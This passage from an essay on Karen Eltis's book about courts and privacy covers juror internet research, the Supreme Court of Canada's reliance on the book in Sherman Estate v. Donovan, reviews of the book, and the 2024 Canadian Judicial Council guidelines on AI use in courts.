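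Posting about the trial causes different problems. If a juror writes on Facebook that the accused looks guilty, friends who have heard none of the evidence will reply with their own opinions. The parties may also learn from the post which way the jury is leaning, and anyone who wants to pressure a juror may learn whom to approach.

Jurors' online research was a familiar problem by the time of the second edition. Crowell (2015), in a bulletin on American judges' use of social networks, wrote that judges knew all too well about jurors doing research on their phones. Eltis wants courts to act before harm occurs, and the first edition's chapter on jurors has a section near the end called "Additional Precautionary and Proactive Means". Controlling the courtroom is only part of the answer, because a rule such as Quebec's 2013 ban on tweeting from its courtrooms does not cover what jurors do at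 home.

Judges therefore depend mostly on their instructions to the jury. Simply telling jurors to stay off the internet may not be enough, since a conscientious juror can easily see a quick search as part of doing the job properly. Judges would do better to explain that the lawyers cannot correct mistakes in material they have never seen.

The Canadian Judicial Council's ethical principles are for judges, so they set no rules for jurors. The closest guidance is that judges should keep up with the technology relevant to their work, which should help them write better jury instructions. If a juror's research comes to light during the trial, the judge can question the juror and, if necessary, remove them or start again with a new jury. The problem is much harder to fix after the verdict, because Canadian law generally forbids jurors to reveal what they discussed.

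## How have courts, judges and law teachers used the book?

The clearest example of a court using Eltis's book is *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021), in which the Supreme Court of Canada restated the test for closing court files and cited the second edition twice. There is much less evidence of the book's use in law teaching. There is better evidence that judges use a later text, the 2024 guidelines on artificial intelligence that Eltis prepared with Martin Felsky.

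### The Sherman estate files

Bernard and Honey Sherman, who were prominent in Toronto business and philanthropy, died in their home in December 2017. The following month, the police announced that they were treating the deaths as homicides. The trustees of the couple's estates needed certificates from a court and asked the judge to seal both files. They wanted to spare the heirs and themselves further intrusion by the press. They also argued that the heirs and trustees might be in danger while the killers were free.

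A judge sealed the files. The *Toronto Star* and Kevin Donovan, who had written about the deaths for the newspaper, challenged the sealing orders, and the Ontario Court of Appeal set them aside. In June 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the trustees' appeal, so journalists could find out who would inherit.

Justice Kasirer, writing for the whole Court, set out three things that a person must show before a judge limits openness:

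1. Openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest.
2. The order is necessary, because no reasonable alternative would prevent that risk.
3. The benefits of the order outweigh its negative effects.

These conditions are close to those the Canadian Judicial Council recommended in 2005, and Kasirer presented them as a clearer version of the existing test. That test had come to cover more interests over the years. In 1994 the Court mentioned only a fair trial. In 2001 it added the proper administration of justice, and in 2002 it extended the test to any important interest with a public side, such as the general interest in keeping commercial information confidential. The parties in *Sherman Estate* disagreed about whether the test also covered privacy.

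Kasirer decided that privacy is an important public interest only where it protects dignity. Almost every case exposes something private, so if any loss of privacy were enough, the first condition would exclude very few requests for sealing. Dignity is at serious risk only when the information goes to a person's "biographical core", and the estate files contained nothing that sensitive. He also found the danger to the heirs speculative, since the trustees had inferred it from the deaths alone. Even a serious risk to privacy would probably not have justified sealing, because a ban on publishing the details would have restricted openness less.

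The third condition is the kind of proportionality test that Eltis favours, and Kasirer explained why it should not be the only test. A judge who simply weighed the two sides would see the distressed person in the courtroom and might give too little weight to the less immediate damage to openness. That is a good reason for a threshold, and it applies to Eltis's approach too, because her most persuasive examples all involve sympathetic individuals.

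The Quebec woman who failed to get her identifying details removed in *J.L. v. A.N.* would probably do better under this test. Kasirer noted that courts have recognized stigmatized work, sexual orientation, experiences of sexual assault or harassment, and stigmatized medical conditions as sensitive, and a sexually transmitted disease is such a condition. Removing her name would protect her without closing the file. The couple in the hypothetical 1990 divorce would have a harder time, at least over their debts and tempers, because the Court repeated that embarrassment is generally not enough.

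### What the Court cited Eltis for

The more important citation is at paragraph 71, where Kasirer cites page 13 of the second edition for the link between losing control of personal information and damage to dignity. He explains that people normally choose what to reveal about themselves, and to whom. A court that puts sensitive details online takes that choice away, and strangers may then judge people by something they never decided to share. Kasirer also cites an essay by David Matheson and an article by Lisa Austin, who had helped draft the Council's 2005 policy.

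This is the idea of privacy as control that Eltis draws from civil law. The Court also drew directly on civil law. A provision of Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge limit openness when public order requires it, "in particular the preservation of the dignity of the persons involved". Kasirer treated this provision as a codification of the national test, and used it to explain why dignity should count when privacy in general does not. He then cited Eltis's 2011 article for the view that basing privacy on dignity helps with the problems of digital communication.

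The Court therefore borrowed from civil law to fill out a rule for the whole country, roughly as Eltis had proposed. But it had other sources for the link between privacy and dignity. Justice Wilson had made it in 1989, in a case about newspaper reports of matrimonial disputes, and the Court had made it again in its 2012 decision about online bullying.

Kasirer uses the book for a smaller point at paragraph 54, where he discusses interests that overlap with privacy, including access to the courts. He accepts that people may decide not to sue if they would have to disclose personal information, citing a 2020 Quebec decision. He then cites page 86 of Eltis's book for the point that the prospect of disclosure could push someone into settling too early, although his sentence is about sensitive commercial information.

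That is part of the book's deterrence argument, but Kasirer did not want privacy to depend on it. The argument does not help a witness, who has no claim to abandon and cannot end the case to avoid exposure. Eltis could reply that witnesses stay away too, as an informant does by refusing to cooperate. But a witness under subpoena has no such choice, and Kasirer's reasoning also covers that witness. The Court relied more on the book's theory of privacy than on its untested prediction about how litigants behave.

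At paragraph 80, Kasirer also discusses practical obscurity, but he cites other scholars instead of Eltis. The phrase comes from an American article by David Ardia. Kasirer cites Ardia, together with Bailey and Burkell, for the point that technology has made information easier to share and cross-reference. He says judges should therefore consider how widely the information would spread if they made no order. He adds that spreading information further can do more harm even when some people already know it. Eltis makes much the same argument, so the lack of a citation shows that the Court could find these ideas in several sources.

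The judgment in *Sherman Estate* gives little support to one of Eltis's positions, that courts should take responsibility for protecting privacy even when nobody has asked. The person who wants an order has to prove the risk, and Kasirer calls the threshold "a high bar". A judge can still leave needless details out of a judgment, but the test does not require it.

The Court had cited Eltis before, in the bullying case *A.B. v. Bragg Communications Inc* (2012). The list of authors in that decision includes her 2011 article but not the book, which had come out the same year. The later decision cites both.

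### What reviewers made of it

In a warm review of the first edition in the McGill Law Journal, Spiesel calls the book "thoughtful, nuanced, and broadly informed" and thinks readers outside the legal profession may also find it interesting. To her surprise, the book moved her because she saw in it Eltis's love for the culture of law. The lawyer Mitch Kowalski also praised the book, in the *Financial Post*.

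Much of Spiesel's review concerns matters that the book leaves out or mentions only briefly, which she attributes partly to lack of space. Spiesel, who had co-written a book on visual material in legal argument, notes that Eltis concentrates on text and does not address multimedia. She gives the example of a court exhibit that contains a copyrighted image. Software that searches the web for copyright violations can recognize the image but cannot detect that a court is using it as evidence, so the exhibit might become the target of a takedown demand.

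A bigger gap is the software that courts run on. Its design can determine which data a court keeps or discards, but the public cannot check those design choices the way it can check a statute or a judge's reasons. Hardly anyone can read a program with millions of lines of code, and companies often keep the code secret.

The companies that sell the software also have their own interests. California spent half a billion dollars on a statewide case management system before its judicial council halted the project in March 2012. Spiesel remarks that vendors and consultants had been the ones to benefit up to then. Eltis had written about the risk of keeping judges' work on government servers. Spiesel points out that a court that moves to a private cloud service may only be replacing one outsider that has its own interests with another.

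Spiesel's Kentucky case raises a different difficulty for Eltis, although Spiesel does not present it as an objection. A teenager reported two boys who had sexually assaulted her while she was unconscious and had shown photographs to classmates. Her name became public, but the juvenile court sealed the records and withheld the boys' names. She thought their plea deal was far too lenient and named them on Twitter. When a lawyer for one of the boys wanted her charged with contempt, she started an online petition that drew fifty thousand signatures. The judge then opened the records, perhaps partly because of the petition.

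Eltis worries that exposure deters people from going to court. In a Kentucky case, however, the court's secrecy angered the teenage complainant, who used publicity to fight it. Treating privacy as control over one's own information would not settle the dispute, because the same facts were about both her and the boys. Spiesel sympathized with her but feared that people might start appealing to crowds before going to court.

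### Teaching, training and scholarship

Law teachers can easily assign Eltis's introduction to the second edition, which a company that sells readings for university course packs offers for $1.60. Its 16 pages probably include the passage on page 13 that the Supreme Court cited. The listing does not show that anyone has assigned the introduction or the book, which would take evidence such as a syllabus.

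Eltis's former post at the National Judicial Institute is also not evidence that the Institute has taught judges from the book, because she left before the book came out. One would need the Institute's course materials to show that. Her work at the Institute may have shaped what she wrote.

Burkell and Bailey (2018), in *Equity at Stake*, cite page 5 of the first edition in a footnote, together with two other works, one of them their own. They are discussing marginalized people, who may have no choice about dealing with the justice system, and the stigmatizing information that may come out when they do. Their point fits Kasirer's about witnesses. These people cannot protect their privacy by staying out of court, so counting the claims that nobody brings would miss the harm to them.

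### The 2024 guidelines on artificial intelligence

On 24 October 2024 the Canadian Judicial Council (2024) issued guidelines on the use of AI in Canadian courts. The title page credits Eltis and Felsky with preparing the text for the Council.

*Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) begins by prohibiting judges from delegating decisions to anyone or anything else, whether a law clerk or a computer program. Judges may still use software to help with their work, and Felsky and Eltis note that some already use AI without realizing it, since ordinary word processors now include it.

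Suppose a judge has drafted a custody decision in French and needs it in English by the morning. The judge can legitimately use AI to translate it, but should use a tool that the court has checked for security. Pasting the draft into a free website would take the family's details and the outcome of the case out of the court's control before the parties have heard the decision. The judge should not ask any AI system, even a secure one, which parent should have custody.

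Several of these concerns come from the book's subject matter. Its first chapter mentions a draft decision that someone emails by mistake, and a free translation site creates the same danger. The book also deals with governments that own the courts' computers, and Felsky and Eltis write that Parliament cannot put a state agency in charge of how independent courts use AI. They also warn that a well-meaning government might introduce an AI service for settling disputes to reduce backlogs, and thereby weaken the public courts.

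The guidelines also raise concerns that Spiesel had found missing from the book. Felsky and Eltis warn that a company may design a system for efficiency or profit when the public needs something else, and that heavy reliance on any proprietary AI could compromise judges' independence. They don't cite Spiesel, and these were common worries about AI by 2024, so there is no reason to think they were answering the review.

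They require any AI tool that a court uses to provide understandable explanations for its output, and compare this to a judge's duty to give reasons. The comparison makes the requirement sound easier to meet than it is. An appeal court can hold a judge to the reasons in a judgment, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its answer. Felsky and Eltis seem aware of the problem, since they concede in a footnote that people may become unable to verify what AI models produce.

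Felsky and Eltis treat litigants' privacy mainly as a question of who may use court data. They say litigants entrust sensitive information to the courts "for safekeeping, not for commercial purposes", and they want courts to avoid helping companies that scrape data. They also warn that an AI system might reveal material from sealed files if its developers had trained it on them. The Romanian company that copied Canadian judgments was an earlier example of commercial reuse. But the idea of safekeeping fits poorly with the open court principle, under which most of a file is public from the start.

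The guidelines are closer in tone to the book's conclusion than to its early advice on social media. Eltis ended the first edition by recommending "cautious openness" towards the networked world, yet she preferred judges to stay off Facebook until clearer rules existed. Felsky and Eltis do not ask judges to stay away from AI, but they want courts to assess a tool's effects on independence, privacy and workload before introducing it, start with a pilot project or controlled test, and keep checking afterwards. They also say that nobody should use the technology without training.

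None of their footnotes cites the book. One quotes Wikipedia's description of the European Union's AI Act, although a co-author had told judges to be very careful with Wikipedia.

Judges appear to use the guidelines. In a survey by the legal magazine Canadian Lawyer, eleven courts said that the guidelines' principles shape how their judges approach generative AI. Some other courts had no AI policy yet. The survey is more direct evidence of the guidelines' use than any available for the book outside the Supreme Court, though it does not show what individual judges do in chambers.

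In *CJC AI Guidelines for Canadian Courts Leave Room for Improvement*, Escott, a research fellow at the University of Victoria who has drafted similar rules, calls the guidelines a significant step but recommends changes to make them more practical and comprehensive. Felsky and Eltis themselves expected the guidelines to need continuous updating. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Guidelines Regarding Lawyers' Use of AI*, a list of Canadian rules from December 2025, still gives the September 2024 version.
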